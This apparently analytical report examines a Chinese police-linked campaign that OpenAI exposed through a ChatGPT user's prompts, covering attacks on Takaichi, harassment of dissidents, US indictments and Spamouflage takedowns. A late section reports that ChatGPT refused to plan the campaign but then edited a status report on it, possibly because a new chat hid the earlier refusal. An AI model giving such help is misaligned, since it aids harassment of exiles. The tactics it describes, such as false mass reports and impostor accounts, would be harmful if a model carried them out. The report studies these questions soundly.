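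Open messaging leaves no doubt about who is responsible for it. *PRC Cognitive Warfare Targets Japan's Security Normalization*, Lee's analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes how it can reach Japanese readers. At the end of March 2026, the state news agency Xinhua published three articles in 24 hours on protests against Japan's missile deployments, focusing on a Tokyo rally that apparently drew only 20 to 30 people. Two of Japan's most popular news aggregators republished the story within an hour of its appearance in Xinhua's Japanese edition. Lee acknowledges that the effects of such tactics are hard to quantify.

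Chinese state media articles can also reach people through chatbots. In August, a researcher asked nine AI models 15 questions about relations between China and Japan for the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026). In English, 62.2% of answers agreed that the Takaichi government's view of history showed a revival of militarism, according to Furuta (2026) in *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* ("Are AI Answers Based on China's or Japan's Claims?"). Chinese state media were among the sources the models cited most, while only 2.2% of the answers cited Japanese government websites. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether China had tried to influence them.

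Analysts disagree about how far Beijing had planned the campaign in advance. Sinopsis' *China's "Special Cognitive Warfare Operation" Against Japan and Its Trajectory* argues that Chinese leaders used Takaichi's Taiwan remarks as a pretext for a campaign they had already prepared. The user's October plan doesn't confirm this, because it concerned subjects such as immigration and tariffs, not Taiwan, and one user's plan can't show what the leadership intended. The six-day delay reported by the Yomiuri suggests that Beijing settled on its response only after Takaichi spoke. Both accounts could be partly right if officials had their accusations of militarism ready and took six days to decide how hard to press them.

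### Whether the same operators were involved

The table compares the covert accounts that OpenAI found with those in the election studies. It leaves out the Yomiuri's work with Sakana AI, which did not isolate a set of fake accounts.

| Source | When the accounts were active | Platforms | Main themes | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Late October and November 2025 | X, Blogspot, Pixiv, YouTube | Far-right links, US tariffs, later Taiwan | At most four views per YouTube upload; 108 for the top Pixiv meme |
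| FDD | Days around the 8 February election | X, Tumblr | Corruption, militarism, a "cult" | Low engagement; over 1,000 views for one tweet |
| Nikkei | From mid-January 2026 | X | Unification Church, calls to resign | Limited, in Nikkei's judgment |
| Japan Nexus Intelligence | From 19 January 2026 | X | Unification Church, militarism, costs for the young | No figures reported |

None of these studies shows that the user's colleagues ran the election accounts. The closest connection is Spamouflage, because Riofrio thought the FDD network was probably part of it and OpenAI noted a resemblance to Spamouflage's methods. But the name covers so much activity that two teams unaware of each other could both fit the description.

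The main overlap in themes is the accusation that Takaichi is an extremist or a militarist. The Unification Church was prominent in the election posts but is not among the six elements of the user's plan. The plan did include US tariffs, which are not among the reported themes of the election posts. FDD doesn't mention the "right-wing symbiont" hashtag. Finding it in one of the election networks would make the case for a connection much stronger.

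The accounts were mostly different from those in OpenAI's report. Those in the Japan Nexus Intelligence study did not exist until January, and at least three-quarters of Nikkei's dated from December or later, so they can't have posted the autumn memes that OpenAI found. The same operators could still have run both sets of accounts. By the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in October, and anyone who wanted to continue would have needed new ones.

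### Reach and the LDP's landslide

The tweet with more than 1,000 views, which accused Takaichi of being in a cult, received only two likes. FDD argues that such networks use fake replies and reposts to get their material into real users' feeds. In one example, six accounts with fewer than ten followers each drew nearly 18,000 views for posts about Trump and fentanyl. FDD did not establish how many of those views came from real people. Some other political content in the same election drew far more views. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation* mentions a YouTube channel of AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics that had nearly six million.

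Takaichi's party then won the election in a landslide. It was the first party since the Second World War to win two-thirds of the lower house on its own, according to George Washington University's *Japan’s Sanae Takaichi Secures a Major Win by a Landslide* (2026). The scale of the victory surprised China's leaders, according to *The party needs an enemy*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

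The campaign failed to stop Takaichi, but the result doesn't prove that it had no effect, because nobody knows how the LDP would have done without it. The party cleared the two-thirds mark by only a few seats, so even a small loss of votes in the right districts could have mattered. The campaign could also have helped Takaichi. Lee writes that China's coercive diplomacy had achieved little beyond strengthening Japanese support for her and drawing condemnation abroad, though Lee was describing open threats, not fake accounts.

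Japanese voters may not have been the main audience for the posts. *中国 2月の衆院選時も認知戦か* (Yahoo! News, 31 March 2026) reports a second analysis by the Yomiuri and Sakana AI, this time of the February election, which found that China had put particular emphasis on posts in English. Commentators thought the effect on the vote was limited and suggested that the posts were meant for foreign journalists and policymakers, whose views the election result would not reflect.

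## Public traces of the harassment of Chinese dissidents

Most of the other targets in OpenAI's case study were Chinese critics of the CCP who lacked the government protection Takaichi had when anonymous accounts attacked her. OpenAI searched for public traces of what operators had supposedly done to these critics and in most cases found a match.

The table ranks the cases by how strongly they suggest that the user had inside knowledge, so a distinctive name ranks above a well-documented event that the press had already covered. None of these cases is as convincing as the anti-Takaichi hashtag.

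| Target | Did the harassment happen? | Does the match suggest inside knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 dissidents, on one website | The site existed; OpenAI doesn't say how many people it listed | Somewhat: the name is very unusual, but every visitor could see it |
| Dissidents with impostors on Bluesky | Very likely | Somewhat: OpenAI cites no earlier reporting, but impersonation is common |
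| Wang Dan and two others | Yes | A little: the combination of names is distinctive, but the posts began around mid-2023 |
| Hui Bo | Look-alike accounts existed; nobody has confirmed the false complaints | A little: anyone on X could see the results |
| Jie Lijian | Yes | Very little: Voice of America had reported the main details |
| Teacher Li and Safeguard Defenders | Yes | Very little: both had described the attacks in public |
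| The X account @xu96175836 | Unknown | OpenAI published no match |

Knowing when the prompts were written could change this order. A description of the website written before OpenAI exposed it in May 2024 would be more impressive than one written in 2025.

### The website and the Bluesky impostors

The user claimed the website was meant to put psychological pressure on the dissidents whose personal information it published. Chinese nationalists use "pro-Japan" as an insult for people they consider traitors, so "pro-Japan exhibition hall" was presumably meant to insult everyone listed. The name leaves little doubt about which site the user meant, but someone who had no part in building the site could also have learned the name from its logo.

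Bluesky is a smaller rival to X, and many X users opened accounts there in late 2024. According to the ChatGPT user, the teams created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents to pre-empt their possible use of the platform. If the real person joined later, followers might not know which account to trust.

OpenAI's investigators searched Bluesky by hand and found five accounts that appeared to impersonate the dissident Hui Bo. According to a free online tool, all five were created on 5 December 2024. Smaller batches of accounts imitated Teacher Li and Cai Xia, a former professor at the Central Party School, where the CCP trains its officials.

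Five impostor accounts created on one day suggest a single operator or team. That could be one person with a grudge, but the batches for Li and Cai make this less likely. The user also gave a reason for the accounts, which outsiders could only guess at and which the creation dates cannot confirm.

### Wang Dan and two other dissidents

Wang Dan, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, had denied an earlier accusation of sexual abuse. The user reported that the public security services had exploited the scandal by inventing claims that tied Wang and two other dissidents to it.

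OpenAI searched for the three names together and found posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr, the design site Behance and elsewhere. The posts always used the same three names, often in homophobic and pornographic language. People posting independently would probably mention Wang alone or add other people, so the repeated combination suggests a shared script.

This is good evidence of coordination, but weaker evidence about the user, who could have come across the posts at any time in the previous two years. OpenAI doesn't name the other two dissidents in this case, which spares them some further attention but also prevents outsiders from repeating the search.

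The user also listed stoking tensions among dissidents as a tactic. A sex scandal is well suited to this because the accused person's colleagues have to decide whether to defend them, and some may quietly stop working with them.

### Hui Bo's restricted account

Hui Bo had about 11,000 followers on X when OpenAI checked the account, far fewer than Teacher Li. The user claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints accusing Hui of breaking X's rules, and that X had restricted the account as a result. The user also said the operators had created dozens of look-alike accounts so that people searching for Hui would find the fakes.

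On 29 November 2025, Hui's account was indeed restricted. A search for Hui's name brought up other accounts with the same name and picture, and the real one was not among the top results. Some of the fakes displayed an email address and a phone number that were not on Hui's profile. OpenAI thought this might have been a further attempt at harassment.

The results fit the user's description well, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. X might have restricted the account for another reason, and the operators might have taken credit for it. X could easily check, since it should have records of who complained about Hui, how often, and how its staff or software responded.

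The claim that dozens of look-alike accounts impersonated Hui Bo is easier to believe because the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders had documented the same tactic on a larger scale. Safeguard Defenders (2023) reported that Twitter, as X was then called, had deleted about 800 accounts impersonating the group in one batch. Twitter wouldn't say how many it deleted in a second batch. The group had separately asked Twitter to remove about 200 more.

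### Jie Lijian's false death

The user claimed that operators had made a fake obituary and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a human-rights activist in Southern California, and posted them online in large numbers. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that false claims of Jie's death had spread on the Chinese internet that August, along with obituaries, memorial photographs and images of gravestones.

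OpenAI added one discovery of its own, an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee". The account was created in July 2023, posted an obituary on 24 August and kept posting until April 2024. OpenAI wrote that it could not attribute the account to any specific operation.

The campaign almost certainly took place, since a news organization and OpenAI found separate traces of it in the same month. The match ranks low only because OpenAI's summary of the user's description adds nothing to the Voice of America article.

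Spreading the hoax on the Chinese internet may have made it crueller. Jie could deny it on X, but people in China need special software to read X, and censors would probably have removed a denial from Chinese platforms, so old friends there might have believed the hoax for some time.

Jie had already reported frightening incidents offline. Chinascope's *Rights Activist in California Received Threats to His Life* describes a man who kept photographing demonstrators in Hollywood and, about a week later, a car that hit Jie's bicycle and left him bruised. Jie suspected that the photographer was stalking the group. No public evidence links the driver to China, but such experiences may make it harder for someone to dismiss a picture of his own gravestone.

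### Teacher Li and Safeguard Defenders

Li Ying, or "Teacher Li", is an artist in Italy who became famous in November 2022 for posting videos and messages from protesters in China. Safeguard Defenders angered Beijing in September 2022 with a report on Chinese police "service stations" abroad. The user named both as targets, but OpenAI published no details of either claim that investigators could search for. OpenAI's main new finding was the X account that attacked both and later Takaichi.

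The harassment is well documented, mostly by its targets. Safeguard Defenders found the same clumsy English sentence about its police report across the internet. A Google search for the exact wording produced 38,700 results in November 2022 and 9,130 the following May. Google's totals are rough, and someone kept deleting and reposting the material, so the group's estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands of posts is very uncertain. The posts seemed intended to bury the report, and Twitter briefly hid content on the subject.

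The group wrote that there was "no way to know" whether the campaign against it had state backing, although the campaign's scale and uniformity suggested a single organizer.

Li faced both online abuse and police pressure. In *Teacher Li*, which Safeguard Defenders published in May 2024, Li describes waking up every morning to hundreds of replies from bot accounts. At first they insulted his parents in words, and later with pornographic drawings. When Li added Xi Jinping's name and picture to his tweets as a test, the insults disappeared and the bots began to praise him. This suggests that software was choosing the replies, but it doesn't show who ran the software.

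According to the fuller text in China Heritage's *Xi Jinping's Empire of Tedium*, an authorized reprint, officials visited Li's parents in China every day from 28 November to mid-December 2022. They wanted Li to delete the account and come home, and threatened to block his parents' pensions. For a time afterwards, each new post by Li brought another visit.

The visitors included officers of the Ministry of State Security as well as the police, so the user's colleagues can't be responsible for all of the harassment of Li. In *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Li's team treats OpenAI's findings as confirmation of years of abuse.

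### The account with no published match

The user claimed that more than 50 fake accounts had targeted @xu96175836, a pro-Taiwan account on X. The fake accounts had supposedly posted hostile comments about it, sent its owner terrorist images in private messages and filed false reports. OpenAI listed this among the claims it had not connected to visible activity.

Only X and the people involved could confirm the private messages, but the hostile comments were public, so investigators could have found some of them if they were still online. OpenAI doesn't say whether it looked and found nothing, or found ordinary insults that could have come from anyone, since an account that argues about Taiwan probably gets many of them.

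### Whether the targets gave up

The user boasted of dissidents who had lost followers or gone quiet, and claimed in some prompts that platforms had taken down dissidents' accounts. OpenAI found three X accounts still active on 30 November 2025, those of Li, Hui and @xu96175836.

This shows that the operations had not silenced those three, but it doesn't refute the user's broader claim. OpenAI doesn't say that the user had listed any of them among the people who gave up. Anyone who did give up would be harder for investigators to find, especially if they had deleted their account. An account can also be active without reaching many people. Hui's was active the day after OpenAI found that it was restricted and that impostor accounts were imitating it.

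A better test would compare how often each target posted before and after the harassment began, and do the same for similar dissidents who were not harassed. Researchers could attempt this because old posts are often public, but they would need the dates of the operations, most of which OpenAI has not published.

The loss of followers is the easiest of these effects to document, at least for Li. In the winter of 2023–2024, more than a hundred people told him that Chinese police had questioned them and urged them to unfollow him. In one call, an officer said that the police were phoning everyone who followed Li and that there shouldn't be "any further issues" once the person had unfollowed. Li warned his followers on 25 February 2024, and about 200,000 of them left within days, according to Safeguard Defenders. That was roughly one in seven of the 1.4 million he had a few months earlier.

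Li lost these followers because they feared the police and because he chose to protect them, even though doing so reduced his reach. There is no sign that hostile posts persuaded them that he was a liar or a spy. A status report crediting the campaign with this loss would therefore have been only partly true.

Pressure can also backfire by removing a dissident's reason to stop. In the BBC's *A cartoon cat has been vexing China’s censors*, Li recalls that after the 2022 protests he had not planned to keep running the account. Then he found that his Chinese bank accounts had been frozen. "That's when I realised - I couldn't go back anymore," he said.

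### Why low engagement doesn't measure harm

Engagement figures are useful for judging the campaign against Takaichi, which aimed to make Japanese readers think less of her. They are a poor measure of abuse directed at one person, who may be the only reader the operators care about. If 300 hostile replies get one view each, the total is only 300 views, but the effect is very different if the same person reads them all.

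A score based on reach doesn't measure how much harassment harms its target. In its June 2026 edition, OpenAI put the Tech and Tariffs campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale because it had stayed on one platform and found little audience. The campaign's operators had also generated comments to harass Chinese dissidents. The score would have been the same even if one of those comments had badly frightened its target.

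A single message can frighten its recipient and lead to an arrest, even if no one likes or shares it. New Lines Magazine's *Critics of Beijing Face Increasing Impersonation Attacks* describes how four armed police officers arrested Andrew Phelan, a commentator on China, at his Melbourne home after a reporter received an email in his name threatening to rape and kill her.

OPB's *Bomb threats shadowed international reporters who covered Chinese celebrity dissident* (2025) reports that fake sex advertisements brought men to the home of Su Yutong, an activist and freelance reporter for Radio Free Asia, and that she also received death and rape threats. Such advertisements can be threatening even if only a few people answer them, because those people may come to the target's home.

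Operators can also pressure a critic by targeting relatives who have nothing to do with politics. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Philly-area journalist criticized the Chinese government. Then they targeted his daughter* (2024), the exiled writer Deng Yuwen describes living with such a campaign, in which fake accounts spread falsehoods about him and his teenage daughter. A parent who could ignore an accusation of plagiarism might still consider giving up writing to protect a child.

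Low engagement doesn't prove that a post did harm either. Many targets presumably block the accounts and get on with their day, and some attacks are so badly made that they amuse the victim. Safeguard Defenders shared one video attacking its work because of its "unintended comedic effect".

### What exiles report

Studies of transnational repression rely heavily on interviews because outsiders cannot see most of the harm. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, and its media partners spoke to 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted for criticizing government policy. The interviewees included dissidents from mainland China and Hong Kong, as well as Uyghurs and Tibetans. Amnesty International interviewed dozens of overseas students in eight European and North American countries, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Students told Amnesty that their relatives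 in China had received threats over the students' activism abroad.

These interviews show that the user's interest in dissidents' families was not unusual. They can't show what share of exiles experience such threats, because the ICIJ team looked for people who had been targeted. Interviewers are also less likely to hear from people who have gone silent out of fear, so the research may underrepresent the most successful harassment.

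Attacks often follow publicity. Safeguard Defenders noticed that hostile posts increased whenever its police report was in the news. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, described a similar sequence after it publicized the case of Guan Heng in December 2025. Guan, who was seeking asylum in the United States, had secretly filmed detention camps in Xinjiang. Teacher Li shared the story, Guan's videos passed three million views, and a group of accounts then began a smear campaign in overseas Chinese communities, where a new arrival would naturally look for friends, work and a lawyer.

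Not knowing which threats are real is part of the harm. Li could not verify many of the threats he received, but some seemed to anticipate real events, such as the questioning of his followers. Safeguard Defenders argues that such tactics aim to create "fear and paranoia" and lead many targets to silence themselves. Targets who can't tell empty threats from real ones have to take precautions against both. Li began to move house frequently after somebody published a former address and his phone number.

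Uncertainty also leads to mistakes about who is responsible. Su at first suspected that the Chinese government was behind bomb threats that used her name. She came to doubt this after an NPR investigation into another dissident, who she says tricked her. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant amended two articles about the same dissident and no longer considers him a reliable source on China's targeting of critics abroad, but stands by its reporting on the bomb threats.

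That episode is a reason to check individual stories, but not to dismiss exiles' testimony in general. Some targets have reason to understate what happened to them. Li, for example, waited a long time to tell the whole story because he didn't want to add to the climate of fear.

Platforms don't always recognize the harm even when the victim reports it. In June 2026, an account on X posted deepfakes of Apple, a Chinese activist in Britain, and celebrated false claims that someone had violently attacked her in London. HRF (2026), a human-rights foundation, said that she had complained several times and that X had found no violation. X suspended the account only after The Guardian contacted its press office.

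## Earlier court records and platform takedowns

American prosecutors and Meta each publicly linked Chinese police to fake accounts in 2023, more than two years before the user asked ChatGPT for help against Takaichi. Both have access to evidence that OpenAI lacks.

### The 912 Special Project Working Group

In April 2023, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment. The prosecutors accused them of harassing critics of the CCP in the United States and elsewhere. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers were current or former members of a Beijing task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group.

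The prosecutors filed a complaint, in which an investigator swears to enough facts to justify an arrest. Some press accounts call it an indictment, but that would require a grand jury. A complaint gives only the government's side. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*, filed in a related case, the FBI agent explained that the affidavit left out facts not needed to justify an arrest and relied on draft translations. The agent also corrected the original complaint, which had attributed a comment to the wrong person.

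The 34 officers have not been tried. The department's page on their case, last updated in November 2024, describes them as at large and presumed innocent. Prosecutors believe they live in China, and a federal court generally can't begin a trial without the defendant. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund told CNN that in such cases it becomes "very, very difficult to actually put the perpetrators in jail" (O'Sullivan, Devine and Gordon, *China is using the world's largest known online disinformation operation*).

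The 89-page complaint describes an office with routines much like those in the user's status reports. A Bloomberg story carried by Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that dozens of officers worked in the Beijing police bureau, with laptops, televisions and beds for overnight work. Shifts had four to ten officers, according to SC Media. In an affidavit, an FBI agent put the number of officers involved across the country in the "hundreds", as O'Sullivan and colleagues noted. OpenAI arrived at a similar figure from the user's claims almost three years later.

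The group's leaders sent "taskings" on particular subjects. In May 2022, for example, they told officers to use the second anniversary of George Floyd's death to draw attention to racism and police brutality in America. New members received a guide to creating accounts with temporary email addresses. It also covered how to interact with other users so that the group wouldn't appear to be flooding a platform.

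The group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several fake personas without getting caught. An officer could do well under this system even if nobody read the posts. The February user's unit evidently counted shares and comments as well. Still, if it had similar incentives, they would help explain why it made 50,000 posts that mostly went unnoticed.

Prosecutors allege that the officers:

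- **Staged conversations.** In September 2021, a Facebook account in the name of Marlon Pindos posted a video mocking an exiled critic, and "Lacey Sutton", "Charlotte Gray" and "Julie Torres" agreed in the comments. All four accounts were allegedly fake.
- **Threatened a prominent critic.** The ministry had issued a standing order to harass this person, whom Bloomberg thought closely resembled the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui. The accounts made death threats and demanded that American authorities arrest the critic.
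- **Disrupted online meetings.** They posted threats in the chat of a Tiananmen commemoration and drowned out another meeting with loud music and screams.
- **Recruited unwitting helpers.** They used fake personas to contact people who seemed sympathetic to China and asked them to spread the group's material, according to the official announcement reprinted by Schmitz (2023), in *Justice Department Charges 40 Chinese Agents in Transnational Repression Scheme*.
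- **Put pressure on families.** Bloomberg reported that the father of one dissident was under house arrest in China.

OpenAI adds that prosecutors accused the officers of doxxing a dissident (publishing someone's private information to expose them to harassment), but the Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention this accusation. OpenAI also wrote that the officers "hacked into livestreams", while the announcement describes only people who joined meetings and made them unbearable. But the activist Chen Pokong told CNN about being ejected from a meeting Chen was hosting, so somebody may also have interfered with the host's controls.

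Schmitz's introduction places the accused officers in the United States, but the announcement below it places them in China or elsewhere in Asia. Their location matters for the February case because the complaint is mainly evidence of what Chinese police could do remotely.

### The Zoom employee and the Tiananmen meetings

In December 2020, U.S. prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin, over disrupted video meetings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*. Prosecutors called Jin's employer "Company-1" in court papers, but Zoom confirmed that it was the company, according to Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020). In April 2023, prosecutors added nine defendants, including six police officers and two officials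 of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. All ten defendants were then at large.

Jin handled Zoom's dealings with the Chinese authorities. In the spring of 2020, they wanted the company to be able to shut down a forbidden meeting within one minute. Jin told a colleague that this would apply even to American users who discussed the Tiananmen massacre. At about the same time, Zoom's chief legal officer began cutting off staff in China from customer data stored in the United States. Jin could no longer do everything the police wanted without help from colleagues in America.

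According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Jin and others got around this by fabricating violations of Zoom's terms of service. They entered meetings to gather supposed evidence and asked a senior employee in the United States to end the meetings and suspend the accounts. That year, they allegedly ended at least four meetings that commemorated the massacre.

Jin also tailored the message to each side. In May 2020, Jin told a police officer that a planned meeting had participants from the United States and Hong Kong. Jin then urged Zoom's compliance staff to act, saying the purpose was to stop "CN users", apparently people in China, from joining. Zoom suspended the host's account.

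The false complaints to platforms that the user described closely resemble this scheme, since both relied on invented violations and fake evidence. But the police had much more power over Zoom than over X, which China already blocks. Zoom wanted to expand in China and feared that the government would block its servers. The user's colleagues apparently had nobody inside X to help them, so they had to fool its moderators or software.

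One of the officers accused in the Zoom case belonged to the ministry's First Bureau, which handles political security. The others were network police, with posts ranging from the ministry in Beijing to a single district of Hangzhou. If the allegations are true, both branches gave Jin instructions about the same commemorations, so the ChatGPT user could have worked in either branch or for a team that served both.

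### Meta's attribution of Spamouflage

Meta's evidence came from its own platforms. In August 2023, Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, announced in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) that the company had for the first time connected many clusters of accounts to one operation, Spamouflage, and linked it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts, according to *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023).

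Meta's investigation began with public reports of attacks on a human-rights organization in late 2022, almost certainly Safeguard Defenders. The reports led its staff to activity on more than 50 platforms and forums. They found groups of accounts in different parts of China, some hundreds of miles apart, that repeatedly used the same proxy servers to disguise their location. Each group worked regular shifts on Beijing time, with breaks for lunch and supper.

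Hundreds of accounts also posted identical comments presented as personal experiences. Some comments included what looked like a serial number, as if the operator had copied them from a list and forgotten to delete the number. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that the operators worked in separate offices but received internet access and instructions from a central source.

These findings are good evidence of central organization, but they don't show that the police were behind it. A private company with several branches could leave the same traces. Meta wrote that it had found links to people associated with law enforcement but didn't explain the links, so outsiders have to trust Meta on this point, much as they have to trust OpenAI about the February user.

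Judging by the 912 complaint, at least part of Spamouflage was probably a police operation. The prosecutors named individual officers and had obtained the 912 group's internal guide. The complaint doesn't use the name Spamouflage, but a Meta spokesperson and private researchers told CNN that the accounts in it were part of that network. The 912 group may not have run all of it.

Meta's and OpenAI's attributions are also less independent than they look. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, was Meta's global threat intelligence lead in 2023 and the first-named author of its report. He also co-wrote the 2019 study by the research company Graphika that gave Spamouflage its name. The companies had different data, but his judgment may have influenced how both interpreted it, which might also explain why they describe the people involved in almost the same words.

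### Low reach and careless work

About 560,000 accounts followed the Pages that Meta removed, but Meta thought the operators had probably bought many of the Pages from spammers, along with fake followers in Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. One Page had advertised lingerie in Chinese before it abruptly began posting in English about riots in Kazakhstan. Fewer than ten accounts had joined the 15 Groups.

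The operators made little effort to correct mistakes. They wrote "Freud" for "Floyd", and in September 2022 they were still announcing US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's August visit to Taiwan. They often posted the same article from the same account five to ten times over a few days. Nimmo and colleagues suggested the operators might simply have been trying to meet a production quota.

Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told CNN that Spamouflage floods conversations so that fewer people see what real users write. Posts can serve this purpose even if they get no likes. Before the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, human-rights groups used the hashtag #GenocideGames to publicize the detention of Uyghurs. Accounts that Linvill attributes to Spamouflage began adding the hashtag to unrelated tweets, which made the original messages harder to find.

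The user's list of tactics also included flooding. The posts may have been meant both to fill a quota and to drown out critics. Researchers can't tell from low engagement whether flooding succeeded. They would have to measure how many people stopped seeing the critics' posts.

### The website that OpenAI found in 2024

In May 2024, OpenAI exposed revealscum[.]com, the website whose logo matched a name in the user's prompts. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) describes how operators used its models in 2023 to fix code for the WordPress theme that controlled the site's appearance. The site published criticism of Chinese people abroad, along with their personal information, and called them "traitors". OpenAI's models did not write any of this material.

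OpenAI had seen somebody work on the website in 2023, and it later read the February user's claim that "cyber special operations" teams had created it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two sets of accounts shared a device, an internet address or any other link. If they did, the user's claim would be far stronger.

In the 2024 case study, the operators asked for comments in Chinese praising a visit to Uzbekistan by China's Minister of Public Security. This points more directly to the police, because few people outside the ministry would care about the visit. OpenAI had not known Spamouflage to cover this subject before. The request is hardly proof, since a contractor could write such comments for a police client, but it fits Meta's attribution well.

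The 2024 campaign reached hardly anyone. OpenAI rated it level 2 on the Breakout Scale and found that in some cases its own investigators seemed to be the only people who had viewed the posts.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer cases reveal more about contractors than about police officers. An indictment over Chinese hacking, made public in March 2025, supports the idea that police share covert work with businesses, but it concerned hacking rather than fake accounts.

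The work reports that OpenAI described in June 2026 are more similar to the user's, and their probable authors also worked for a contractor. But OpenAI is also the source for these reports, so they can't independently confirm its February findings. Google's comment to Reuters about Spamouflage in Japan is more independent, but Google didn't attribute the activity to the police.

### Which tactics recur

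Six of the eight tactics in the table had precedents in the older cases. The table leaves out basic tactics, such as insulting people from fake accounts, which appear in nearly all of those cases.

| Tactic | Earlier allegation or finding | The user's version |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting online events | Threats, music and screams in video meetings | Hacking dissidents' livestreams |
| Recruiting helpers | Messages to people sympathetic to China | Requests to Japanese influencers |
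| False complaints | Invented violations, passed on by a Zoom employee | Mass reports, some with fake evidence |
| Exposing personal information | The revealscum website; one dissident in the 912 case, according to OpenAI | The same website |
| Pressure on relatives | A father under house arrest | Hostile posters near relatives' homes |
| Look-alike accounts | Dozens on X imitating one exile, according to Linvill | Similar accounts on X and Bluesky |
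| Forged US court documents | Not in the Justice Department's announcements or Meta's report | One unfinished attempt |
| Posing as US immigration officials | Not in the Justice Department's announcements or Meta's report | One warning to a dissident |

The last two claims have the least support from earlier cases, and the acts they describe would require the most knowledge of American institutions. But prosecutors had previously alleged that Chinese police could get people in the United States to carry out tasks for them. The day they announced the 912 charges, prosecutors also announced the arrest of two men accused of operating an illegal Chinese police station in Manhattan. The ministry had allegedly asked one of them to confirm a dissident's location, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Chinese government officials in broad scheme to suppress dissent abroad*. Sending someone to pose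 as an official would go further, but it wouldn't require a new kind of network.

The overlap could mean that the user belonged to the same organization as the accused officers. But the user claimed to work with a provincial team, so the most likely connection is that different offices of the ministry shared methods. The charges may not have stopped these offices. The false obituaries of Jie Lijian, for example, appeared about four months after prosecutors announced the 912 case.

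The user could also have learned the methods from the news. The complaint and Meta's report were public by 2025, and Chinese police had an obvious interest in finding out what their opponents knew. Nimmo and colleagues noticed that Spamouflage shared several unusual habits with a Russian operation, including the use of a British student forum. They thought operators might learn from one another, partly by reading public reports about covert campaigns. Two Chinese teams could even more easily end up with the same methods.

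A list of more than 100 tactics would also overlap with almost any record of online harassment. OpenAI chose which tactics to compare with the Justice Department's allegations and hasn't published the rest, so readers can't tell whether the matches make up most of the list or a small part of it.

A better test would be to compare details that never became public. Prosecutors have the 912 group's guide for new members, and OpenAI has the user's status reports. If the documents share unusual terms, headings or ways of scoring officers' work, it would be hard to argue that the user had merely read about the case.

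## What ChatGPT and other AI models contributed

Chinese police officers allegedly staged conversations between fake Facebook accounts in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The kind of campaign the user described therefore doesn't depend on AI, although AI could make it cheaper, larger or harder to detect. As far as OpenAI could see, ChatGPT's part was mostly editing.

| Task | Who or what did it | Evidence |
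|---|---|---|
| Editing and polishing status reports | ChatGPT | OpenAI saw the requests |
| Drafting a report that mentioned 300 operators | The user, with ChatGPT's help | OpenAI saw the request |
| Planning the campaign against Takaichi | The user and perhaps others; ChatGPT refused | OpenAI saw the request and the refusal |
| Making the posts and memes | People, other AI models or both | OpenAI's examination of the posts; AI labels on some cartoons |
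| Faking "screenshots" for complaints to platforms | An unnamed AI tool | The user's claim |
| Monitoring, profiling and translation | AI models, mostly on local computers | The user's claim |
| Arrests, posters and visits | People | The user's claim |

OpenAI wrote that the posts it found did not appear to come from its models, but did not explain how it checked. It could have searched its records for the same text, as it presumably did in the Fish Food case. Such a search would miss a post that somebody had reworded.

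Lyngaas went further and wrote that other tools generated much of the network's content. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from OpenAI's finding. A post that didn't come from ChatGPT could have been written by another model or a person, and the user claimed that the province had 300 people for such work.

### Why ChatGPT edited reports on a campaign it had refused to plan

ChatGPT refused to advise on the six-part plan against Takaichi, but about two weeks later it apparently agreed to polish a report on the same campaign. Advice on the plan could have made a future campaign work better, while the report only described what people had already done. A journalist or human-rights researcher might also have good reason to ask for help with a similar document.

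This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the campaign was still going on. Better reports can also help a unit get more staff or spread its methods to other provinces. A human editor who had refused to help with the plan would probably have seen its connection to the report and refused to edit that too.

ChatGPT may not have been able to connect the two requests. If the user opened a new chat, the model might have had no access to the earlier refusal. OpenAI doesn't say whether the requests were in the same chat, which version of the model answered them, whether ChatGPT objected to anything while it edited, or whether the company considers the editing a mistake. Investigators may already have been watching the account by then and let it continue, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

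### The user's claims about locally run models

According to the status reports, the teams used AI systematically to monitor and profile people, translate, create content and write internal documents. They mainly used open-weight models on their own computers. In one monthly report, the user named three models that teams in the province had "experimented with":

- **DeepSeek-R1** is a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It works through a problem in writing before it answers, which helps with tasks that take several steps, such as piecing together a profile from scattered posts.
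- **Qwen2.5** is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smallest run on a laptop and the largest need a powerful server. They can translate, summarize and write posts in many languages.
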